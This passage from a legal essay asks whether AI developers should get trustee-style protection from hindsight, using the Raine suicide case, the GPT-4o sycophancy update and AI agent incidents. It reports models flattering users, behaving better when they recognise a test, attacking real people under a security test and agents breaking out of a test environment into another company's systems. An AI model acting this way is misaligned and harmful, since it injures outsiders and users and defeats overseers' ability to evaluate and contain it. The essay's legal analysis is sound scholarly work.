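It is much harder to establish what OpenAI knew. The Raines say that safety staff objected, but the public record does not show what those staff had found or feared. If they had reported that the model gave dangerous answers to users in crisis, a prudent developer would have delayed the release to fix the problem. If they had only wanted more time, as testers of a new product usually do, their objection would weigh less.

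OpenAI also knew that, five days before the launch, it had replaced its old guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour with a document called the Model Spec. The old guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for "inappropriate content", which included content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, though the passage they quote is narrower. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation".

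The Raines allege that OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. There is also a humane reason for it, since a flat refusal might leave a person in crisis with nobody to turn to. A prudence review would look for the reasoning behind the new rule. Advice obtained from clinicians before May 2024 would help OpenAI considerably. The Raines cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended telling suicidal users at once that ChatGPT is not human and directing them to other people. The letter alone cannot show what OpenAI should have known sixteen months earlier, although the same advice may already have been available.

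### A week of testing, or the wrong test?

The Raines argue more specifically that OpenAI failed to ask how GPT-4o would behave in conversations of several turns. In August 2025 the company published test results for a newer model, GPT-5. According to the complaint, these results suggest that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, recording one answer to each. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing instructions for self-harm in those single-question tests. When OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5 percent.

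If those figures are right, a short inquiry might have found the weakness. If the model fails in 26.5 percent of such conversations, a tester who tries ten of them has a 1 − 0.735¹⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of seeing at least one failure. The testing could take an afternoon, although designing good test conversations would take longer. Months of testing with single questions, however, might have revealed nothing. The choice of test may therefore matter more in this case than the alleged loss of time.

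The later result does not prove that OpenAI should have run the longer test in 2024. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times between the launch and the later test, so the version it tested may have behaved differently from the one it launched. Test conversations are also often deliberately difficult, so a failure rate of 26.5 percent in them does not mean the model failed that often in ordinary use.

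But the Raines have an argument that doesn't depend on hindsight. They say OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, with a memory of earlier chats that was on by default. A company that builds such a product has an obvious reason to test its safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI might reply that developers normally tested safeguards with single questions at the time, and a court would need expert evidence about what other developers were doing in spring 2024. Even if they all tested this way, a common practice can be negligent, as in the tugboat case.

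OpenAI could have delayed the May 13 launch by a few weeks. ChatGPT already ran on earlier models, so users would have kept the service and only waited longer for an improvement. OpenAI could also have given the new model to a small group, or left the memory feature off until it had tested long conversations. A missing test is harder to excuse when the company had such easy alternatives.

A court might compare OpenAI's testing with the company's own plans. If the company did schedule months of evaluation but carried out only a week, the schedule would be good evidence of what its own experts had thought necessary. In *Hunter*, the case about Kodak shares, the New York courts likewise counted a trustee's breach of its own internal policies against it. But a developer may plan more testing than the law requires, and treating every plan as a legal minimum would encourage companies to plan less.

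The review would probably find against OpenAI if it considered only the allegations, and would probably find in its favor if it considered only OpenAI's answer. The six steps cannot settle that dispute, but they identify the documents that might, such as the original test schedule, the staff's written objections and a list of the mental health tests with their results.

### Warnings after the launch

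OpenAI's later decisions may matter more to the Raines' case than the launch. Adam became a regular user about four months after the launch, and OpenAI kept changing the model and its rules while he was using it. According to the complaint, OpenAI revised the Model Spec on February 12, 2025, moving suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The revised version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. A court would review that revision as a separate decision, taking into account whatever OpenAI had learned since the May launch.

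On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say when it learned this. The Raines allege that OpenAI either discovered the weakness while testing GPT-4o before the launch or learned of it in the months afterwards. The timing might hardly matter under strict liability, but in a prudence review it determines whether the court examines the decision to release the model or a later decision to keep it available.

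If staff knew of the weakness in May 2024, the launch looks imprudent. If they learned of it in January 2025, the launch could have been prudent, but OpenAI then had to decide whether to warn users, limit long conversations or withdraw the model. If they learned of it only after Adam's death, the Raines could not rely on what staff knew and would have to show that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the weakness sooner.

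A company's computers may also record a warning that none of its staff reads. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's use as it rose to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, and that 67 percent of his conversations included mental health themes. OpenAI was claiming more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to the motion filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, so its staff could not have followed each of them. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, the company similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

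In a prudence review, the court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have set up an alert for users whose conversations showed a growing risk of suicide. It could then avoid deciding whether a company "knows" everything on its servers. The Raines argue that OpenAI had the necessary technology, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. But recognising a song lyric is easier than recognising that someone is in danger, and an alert would cause false alarms and reduce privacy. The court would have to weigh these drawbacks against the lives an alert might save, without a formula for doing so.

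### The update of April 2025

The second decision came shortly after Adam's death and cannot have contributed to it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, OpenAI admits that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The account was not tested under questioning in court, but much of it is against OpenAI's interest, which makes it more believable.

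The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and the company believes this weakened the main part of the score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin instead pointed to the unintended effects of a system message (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). The two explanations are compatible, but a court would need to know how much each cause contributed, because different tests might have caught them.

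Before launch, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec discouraged it, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but launched it because users had responded well.

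OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". A prudence review should give that judgment little weight, because the company made it after seeing what happened. Looking back, OpenAI also wrote that the testers had been "hinting at something important", but hindsight can easily make a vague remark look like a clear warning. The facts OpenAI had before launch are much better evidence.

On those facts, the users' approval should have reassured OpenAI very little, because people often like flattery. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 updates are too sycophantic to release, and that 90 percent of these get good ratings from users and 60 percent make testers uneasy. Suppose that 70 percent of the sound updates get good ratings and 20 percent make testers uneasy. If ratings and unease are unrelated within each group, 54 sycophantic updates and 126 sound ones will both get good ratings and make testers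 uneasy. The chance that such an update is sycophantic is 54 out of 180, or 30 percent. Based on the testers' unease alone, the chance would be 25 percent, so the good ratings raise it slightly.

The figures are invented, but OpenAI could have estimated similar ones from its own history. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt vaguely uneasy about all of them and the others had been fine, their remark about this one was weak evidence. It deserved much more attention if they had rarely made such remarks.

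The review's clearest finding is that a prudent developer would probably have tested the update for sycophancy before releasing it. OpenAI had recognised sycophancy as a fault, its training changes could plausibly encourage it, and some of its experts were uneasy. It could have kept the old version running for a few more days while it checked. The hardest objection to answer is that every update could go wrong in dozens of ways, and a company cannot test for all of them. That would be a good defence if nobody had thought of the fault, but OpenAI's staff already knew about sycophancy.

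To recover damages, a claimant would still have to prove that the test would have exposed the problem, that OpenAI would then have held the update back, and that a conversation during those few days caused an injury. If OpenAI has kept a copy of the update, experts could check the first point by running a sycophancy test on it now.

OpenAI did better after the launch. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Few trustees have reversed an investment so quickly, though selling shares at a loss costs more than restoring an older model. However, OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and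 had not announced it properly, so users had little warning that the model might behave differently.

### Finding a prudent developer to compare with

The comparison with a prudent developer is the hardest step in both cases. A court judging a bank can hear from many other banks about how they handle concentrated holdings, but only a few companies were building models as capable as GPT-4o in 2024, and they had good commercial reasons to keep their test methods private. If one rival had tested long conversations and another had not, a court would have no obvious way to decide which was prudent.

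Published accounts make the comparison easier over time. OpenAI at first said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a longer account three days later, it described the missing test and promised to add one. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user tests looked good.

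After that, OpenAI would have found it much harder to defend a second update released in the same way, because it knew what had gone wrong and had promised to act differently. Other developers could read the account too, so a rival that trained a chatbot on users' ratings in June 2025 and released it without any test for sycophancy could not easily have claimed the danger was unknown.

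## What counts as knowable when the developer decides what to test?

A trustee mostly relies on information that other people produce, such as audited accounts and market prices, and has a duty to check it. Even if the bank in the Janes case had never opened Kodak's annual report, a court could still have read the report years later to see what the bank had missed.

An AI developer produces much of the evidence about its own model. If it never tests how the model behaves in long conversations, there may be no result for anyone to find. A rule that judged developers only by what they actually knew at release would therefore favour a company that ran few tests over one that ran many and recorded some bad results.

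### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Companies that make dangerous products have commercial reasons not to search too thoroughly for risks, since bad findings can hurt their reputation. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives them another. A developer that investigates can cite its diligence as proof of care. But its records may also help a claimant show that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

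Ramakrishnan takes this argument from the law on toxic substances, specifically Wendy Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, which discusses how the rules on proving causation give manufacturers a reason not to produce evidence. Someone who believes a chemical made them ill normally has to show that it can cause that illness, which is very hard if nobody has studied the chemical. Margaret Berger, another legal scholar Ramakrishnan cites, explained the same year why a company might rationally conclude that testing and disclosure were not in its interest.

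To see how this could work for AI, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a fault that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the fault, and fixing it would cost $30 million. A developer that finds the fault will fix it, because it would almost certainly lose in court if it released the model anyway. Testing therefore costs the developer $4 million on average, which is $1 million for the test plus 10 percent of the $30 million fix.

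Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million, so the public is better off if the developer tests. But suppose injured people could prove their case only 20 percent of the time, because no records show what the developer missed. The developer would then expect to pay $2 million in damages, and would save money by skipping the test.

The temptation may be stronger in AI than in other industries. Regulators of chemicals, cars and consumer goods can demand tests or reports and punish companies that hide hazards. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI development, although recent state laws require the leading developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm.

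The causation rule can also affect how a developer releases a model. If a criminal carries out a cyberattack with a model downloaded from the internet, the victims may be unable to prove which model was used. If the model had run on the developer's own servers, usage records might have identified it. So a developer that publishes the weights may be harder to sue, even though it has chosen the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law partly offsets this, because a court may find it careless to choose the riskier form without a good reason.

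### What reasonable tests would have shown

The main legal response to deliberate ignorance is constructive knowledge, which here means treating the developer as if it knew whatever reasonable tests would have revealed, whether or not it ran them.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, retells the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it could catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the neighbour's property. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to have understood the danger, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person. The same standard would not excuse a developer for failing to understand its own model.

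Constructive knowledge can make it negligent to sell a product at all. Ramakrishnan quotes *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

In the example above, testing would be cheaper for the developer once injured people could win more than 40 percent of the time. Constructive knowledge can raise their chances that far only if they can prove what the missing test would have found. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks such proof will often be too difficult, because nobody can trace a harmful answer through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have eased the burden of proof in similar cases. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the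 injured person would have heeded a proper warning. A court could likewise presume that a reasonable test would have found the fault, and let the developer try to show otherwise by retesting a stored copy of the model.

### Who decides which tests were reasonable?

In a lawsuit, a jury would usually hear expert witnesses and then decide what the developer should have known. By then, everyone in the courtroom would know which test would have caught the fault. Before the release, that test might have been one of thousands the developer could have run. If a court assumes that any test that would have caught the fault was a reasonable one, it is using hindsight to establish constructive knowledge.

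A court can reduce that danger by looking for something that suggested the test beforehand, such as the model's intended use, a published paper, a complaint about an earlier version or a rival's practice. OpenAI's April 2025 update is a fairly easy case, because the company's staff had already discussed sycophancy. It would be much harder to blame a developer for missing a fault that nobody had connected with its type of model.

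The developer should not have the final say on what counts as reasonable testing, since it could then approve whatever it had done. Its few rivals are not much better guides because they have the same reason to avoid bad news. Many outside testers also depend on the developers for access to models.

In a later article, *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes a way to discourage developers from staying ignorant of how their systems could fail. The paradox is that ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will go wrong, while its creators often could with enough time and money but currently have little incentive to try. People tend to expect human-like behaviour from a system that talks like a human, so Rane thinks the law should not rely on users to foresee the danger. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the jury was not persuaded by Tesla's argument that the driver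 should have been paying attention and stepped in when its self-driving software failed.

Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough studies of its model's behaviour, with data and code that others can check. It could also show that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses. A developer that had avoided testing would have nothing to offer in its defence. But a representative sample is hard to define, because people use a general-purpose model for almost everything, and somebody still has to decide which uses to include.

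Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead penalize developers for not looking for harms. A developer that negligently injured someone would owe damages beyond the victim's loss if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It could face a similar penalty if it had not hired competent, independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers might have to pay personally if the company had skipped a specific precaution that a comparable developer used. That last proposal would make the most careful company the benchmark for the others, at least for extreme harms.

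These penalties would apply only after an injury and a successful lawsuit, and a developer might still gamble that neither will happen. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem, and wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to check developers' investigations before harm occurs.

### How general must the foreseen risk be?

Even if a developer runs every reasonable test, its model may cause harm in a way it didn't expect. The developer can still be liable if it should have foreseen that type of harm. A Mississippi case is an extreme example.

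In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), which Rane calls the flaming rat case, a young man was cleaning his employer's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of one of the machines, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted the rat, but the court held the company liable because an explosion is a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame.

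Rane takes this reasoning further, arguing that erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk because everyone in the field knows that AI models sometimes behave erratically. On this view, companies should deploy AI only with reasonable precautions, "if at all", and a developer could not use its model's unpredictability as an excuse. But if "the model may do something unexpected" counts as foreseeing a risk, then every harm from AI is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer separates careful developers from careless ones. A trustee can always foresee that shares may fall, yet courts do not hold trustees liable for every loss.

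The company in the rat case faced a specific hazard, fire, and the obvious precaution was to clean the machines with something else or turn off the heater. A developer cannot work out from "erratic behaviour" what to test or fix. It would be more useful to describe the risk at a level of detail that would have helped the developer choose a precaution. "The model may encourage suicide in long conversations" is specific enough to suggest a test. "The model may cause harm" is too broad, and the exact words the model wrote to one user are too narrow.

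Some faults may be impossible to predict or prevent with present science. Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with these, because the developer took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer can still choose not to release the model. In the English case of *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid reasoned that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game would put others in substantial danger. Ramakrishnan also found no lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

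So even a very unpredictable model can be judged by ordinary prudence. The court would ask how large the remaining risk appeared at the time and whether the benefits of releasing the model justified it. A trustee faces a similar choice with an investment they cannot properly evaluate, and can always decline to buy it.

### How well do tests predict behaviour?

Constructive knowledge rests on the assumption that a reasonable test would have shown how the model behaves when people use it. This assumption is getting weaker for advanced models.

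The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, AISI wrote that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". Tests can miss such failures because some recent models recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use.

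A small experiment in November 2026 suggests that a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat by taking an improper shortcut. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate some kinds of misbehaviour by a factor of about five.

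In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this awareness in the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, another of its recent models, during automated safety tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for the earlier model Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

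A court could use these figures against a developer that relied on good test results. The developer would have known that its tests might mislead it, and a claimant could ask why it had not measured the effect before release. The developer might reply that such measurements are expensive and the methods are new. That is a reasonable answer in 2026, but it will become less convincing as the methods improve. A prudent developer that could not measure the effect in time would have relied less on the tests and more on a gradual release with close monitoring.

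Bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the test. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

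Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence that the model does not behave as intended, even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real. After this advice, a developer that dismissed a bad result on that ground would struggle to claim that it could not have known of the danger.

### The intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve a set of cybersecurity problems, and the company had not intended them to attack anyone.

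OpenAI was running the agents in an isolated test environment, not as part of a public release, and had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, although another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. A prudence rule that covered only release decisions would therefore miss this incident. Ramakrishnan makes the same criticism of product liability, which does not cover a model that escapes from internal testing and causes trouble outside. Negligence can cover it, and a court would examine OpenAI's choice to run the test under those conditions.

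OpenAI would struggle to argue that this type of harm was unforeseeable. It had put the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, which suggests it already saw some danger in letting them out. OpenAI says nobody had known of the particular weakness, but the rat case shows why that may not matter. The main dispute would be over whether OpenAI had taken enough care.

OpenAI reports that in May its agents communicated with one another in ways that staff did not expect. In early July, agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The signs from May might look clearer now than they did then, since unexpected messages between agents are very different from an attack on another company. The outage is much stronger evidence,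 because the agents had already damaged a system that they were not supposed to touch. After the outage, a prudent developer would probably have paused similar tests until it understood what had happened.

OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the intrusion as unsafe. A court would want to know why the company had not used them in the test. Turning off a model's refusals may be necessary to measure what it can do, but an alarm that alerts staff need not interfere with the measurement.

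The company was doing the kind of investigation that the doctrine of constructive knowledge is meant to encourage, and a developer that ran no cybersecurity tests would not have had this accident. If courts punished every accident during testing, developers would have another reason to test less. A better rule would require developers to test carefully, just as a chemical company must study its products without poisoning its neighbours.

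AISI's accident in the same month gives OpenAI a partial defence. If a specialised government tester also failed to keep its agents within bounds, perhaps reasonable organisations had not yet understood how serious the problem was. But the two situations were different, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Both organisations may also simply have been careless. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the accident. By October 1, it had introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) had described the accident as "one of several across the sector". Any developer that had a similar accident after that would have almost no chance of persuading a court that it was unforeseeable.

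Even a clear finding of carelessness might not lead to compensation. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend money to understand the threat. Negligence law currently offers no remedy for this kind of loss. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty of care to cover some of these cases.

### Public warnings as evidence

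On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Associated Press, *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the July incident and that OpenAI did not discover it until days later. It also lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

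The groups are asking for an injunction, a court order that controls future conduct, rather than damages. A bar on hindsight would hardly affect such a case, because a judge deciding what the companies may do next can consider everything known today. So the court may never decide what OpenAI should have foreseen before July.

But the complaint shows how lawyers could use the companies' own words in a claim for damages. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go very badly.

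In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI companies have. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' lawyers to press for less of it. They say the companies will likely answer that frequent warnings, combined with real efforts to protect users, are a sign of care.

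How much a warning proves depends on how specific it was and what the company did next. Altman's 2015 remark makes it hard for OpenAI to say that it never imagined AI could be dangerous, but he wasn't talking about how to run a cybersecurity test eleven years later. A memo from early July 2026 recommending a pause in testing, if one existed, would be far more damaging. The "concentration" stamp beside the Kodak shares hurt the bank in the Janes case because it referred to the specific problem.

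If courts treated every general warning as an admission, companies would learn to keep quiet. Constructive knowledge limits what a single company can gain from silence, since a court can still treat it as knowing what its rivals and outside researchers have published. But if the few leading companies all took their lawyers' advice and stopped publishing their findings, there would be much less public knowledge for a court to attribute to any of them.

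## Where does the comparison with trust investment fail?

Once a court has worked out what a developer should have known, it must still decide whether the developer deserves a trustee's protection from hindsight. Trust law can ignore hindsight partly because the beneficiaries who bear the losses also receive the gains, and because the trustee may not invest for its own benefit. AI releases lack these and several other features of trusts, and a legislature could make up for only some of the missing ones.

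### Strangers who agreed to nothing

The bar on hindsight is part of an arrangement that the trust's founder chose. John McLean picked the Amorys and told them to use their own judgment. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a founder who wants more certainty can restrict or remove the prudence rule. Beneficiaries can also excuse a trustee's performance if they are all "capable and not misinformed", according to the comments that the Maine Legislature reprinted.

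Few beneficiaries agree to the terms in advance, though. Harvard and the hospital objected to the Amorys' plan but had to accept it. This was still fair to them because the money was a gift. McLean could have left them nothing, so they had little reason to complain that he left them something risky. An AI developer did not give injured people their health, so it cannot attach conditions to that health.

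Users are more like beneficiaries than strangers are, because they benefit from the model and usually click to accept its terms of service. But their consent is weak by the standards of trust law. Ciaccio refused to treat Cynthia Janes's remark that she "loved Kodak" as informed consent, and most users probably know less about how a chatbot can fail than she knew about Kodak. Adam Raine was also only 16, and American law lets minors cancel most contracts.

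AI can harm people who never agreed to its risks. A criminal might use a model to empty the bank account of someone who has never used an AI product. Trusts can harm outsiders too, but courts do not apply the prudence standard to those claims, because it covers only what the trustee owes the beneficiaries. If a loose balcony falls from a trust's apartment building onto a passer-by, the passer-by sues under ordinary tort law. A trust that owned a toy factory would face the same product liability as any other toy maker. The trustee could not defeat either claim by showing that it had chosen the trust's investments carefully.

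Trust law sometimes even requires trustees to disregard the interests of outsiders. The Act's drafters write that a trustee breaches the duty of loyalty by accepting lower returns to support a social cause. A developer that followed this rule literally would give no weight to the people its model might hurt, unless they counted as its beneficiaries. A prudence standard for AI would therefore have to take its duty to strangers from negligence law.

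Developers could reply that negligence law already leaves some injured strangers without compensation. A driver who takes every reasonable care and still hits a pedestrian normally owes nothing, even though the pedestrian never agreed to bear that loss. One common justification is that everyday risks are roughly mutual, since most pedestrians also travel by car and nearly everyone sometimes endangers others. But an AI developer exposes millions of people to a risk that they don't impose on it. They may benefit from advances such as new medicines, but someone can be badly hurt before receiving any benefit. The losses can also be much larger than in trust investment, because a trust can normally lose no more than its fund, while a model could cause more harm than its developer can pay for.

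A legislature could narrow this gap by making the protection depend on who was injured. A business that understands what it is buying could agree in its contract that the developer's decisions won't be judged in hindsight, much as a founder sets the terms of a trust. Strangers and ordinary users would keep their present claims. But developers would then get no new protection in cases like the Raines', the cases they have most reason to worry about.

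### Gains that do not make good a loss

A trustee who holds twenty different shares expects some of them to fall. The Act's drafters quote the law professor Jonathan Macey, who wrote that in a well-diversified portfolio the gains in one investment "will cancel out the losses in another". They cancel out because the same people receive the gains and bear the losses. A beneficiary who loses $20,000 on one share and makes $30,000 on another is $10,000 better off. Suppose that a model saves a thousand people $1,000 each in legal fees and gives one woman advice that costs her $500,000. The public as a whole is $500,000 better off, but the savings went to other people and do not reduce her loss.

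The Amory case involved a smaller version of this problem, because the widow received the dividends while the college and the hospital bore the loss. The modern Act requires trustees to act impartially between beneficiaries and consider their differing interests. The US Airways pension case is a closer match for a chatbot user. Each fund in that case had to be prudent in itself, and a chatbot user is similarly not protected by other people's successful conversations.

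Offsetting is easier to defend ex ante, because nobody knows before a release who will be hurt, and everyone might reasonably prefer to take the chance. Suppose 10 million people use a model for health questions, and 1,000 of them would have died within a year without it. The model prevents 100 of those deaths by spotting illnesses early, but causes 10 other deaths through bad advice. Deaths fall to 910, so an average user would be sensible to accept the risk.

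But suppose all 10 deaths the model causes are among 50,000 users who were already in a mental health crisis. If the benefit is spread evenly, the model lowers every user's risk of death by 10 in a million, but it also raises the risk for those 50,000 by 200 in a million. They would be wise to refuse, even though the release saves lives overall.

A prudence review could deal with this by adapting the duty of impartiality. The court would consider the benefits and risks for each group the developer could have identified, and ask whether the developer could have protected the worst-affected group at a reasonable cost. This should lead to better release decisions, but it would not compensate the families of the ten people if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

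Large public benefits can be a good reason to release a model without being a good reason to deny compensation to the people it injures. The two questions are hard to separate in a trust, because the people who bear the loss would also have received the profit. The wider benefits that Ramakrishnan wants courts to count are a strong argument against discouraging useful releases, but a much weaker argument for making injured people bear the losses from releases that benefit everyone else.

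### Loyalty and profit

The Act requires a trustee to invest "solely in the interest of the beneficiaries". Its drafters treat this duty as part of prudence, and write that a fiduciary "cannot be prudent" in investing if it sacrifices the beneficiaries' interests. In their example, a trustee puts the trust's money into a second mortgage on land the trustee owns. The Act no longer bans second mortgages, but this one is wrongful however promising it looks.

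The bar on hindsight is easier to accept when the trustee is loyal. A loyal trustee has little to gain from taking too much risk, so when it loses money, the likely explanations are bad luck and honest misjudgment. A trustee with a conflict of interest may have taken the risk for its own profit and written its memos to justify a choice it had already made. American courts are therefore strict with trustees who deal with themselves without permission. Under the "no further inquiry" rule, such a trustee can be liable even if the terms were fair, and may have to hand over its profit.

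A developer hopes to profit from almost every release, so if a court applied this rule literally, nearly every launch would be a breach. That would be too strict, since trustees are also allowed to be paid. But a professional trustee often charges a percentage of the fund, so its income rises when the beneficiaries prosper. A developer also needs satisfied users, but its revenue can grow while its model harms a few of them or harms strangers. Launching before a rival can benefit the company greatly and the public very little. If the Raines can prove that Altman moved the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google by a day, they will have a clear example of this.

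Under trust law, a trustee with a conflict of interest can usually go ahead with a deal if the trust's founder authorised the conflict, properly informed beneficiaries consent, or a court approves the deal in advance. A developer cannot get consent from everyone its model might hurt, but it could leave the final decision to people whose pay does not depend on the launch date, or ask an independent body to approve the release. If it did neither, a court could read its internal records more sceptically.

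Negligence law does not need these arrangements, because it assumes that companies act for profit and gives their judgment no special deference. A developer that wanted both a trustee's protection from hindsight and a company's freedom to pursue profit would be asking for the benefits of both bodies of law without the burdens that accompany them.

### Technology companies as fiduciaries

Some scholars have instead tried to apply the duty of loyalty to technology companies. In the best-known proposal, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies such as Google and Facebook should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Balkin (2015) explained that these companies keep their operations secret and encourage people to trust them, while users cannot monitor what happens to their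 information. According to a review on Jotwell, he wrote that the companies must not "act like con artists" who win people's trust to get their data and then betray them. He accepted that their duties might be more limited than those of traditional fiduciaries.

The main critique of the information fiduciary model is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their objection that the model could solve "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders. A trustee does not have this conflict, because it has no shareholders with a claim on the trust's money.

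Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, gives a different reason why courts and legislatures never adopted Balkin's idea. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of power and a person made vulnerable by trust, and Marks argues that digital platforms lack all three. AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions often have them. To decide whether a system creates fiduciary duties, Marks would look at how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation and how people actually rely on it. The company would owe duties only within the role the system took on, so a chatbot sold as a tax adviser might create a duty of loyalty about tax but would not create one about medical care. The company could not avoid these duties through its standard terms of service.

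*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes similar duties for AI agents that act for consumers. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent's choices, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously harmed the users' interests. In one example, an AI travel agent books an expensive hotel belonging to a partner without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. Companies would also need users' consent before using their data for anything beyond the task, and before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

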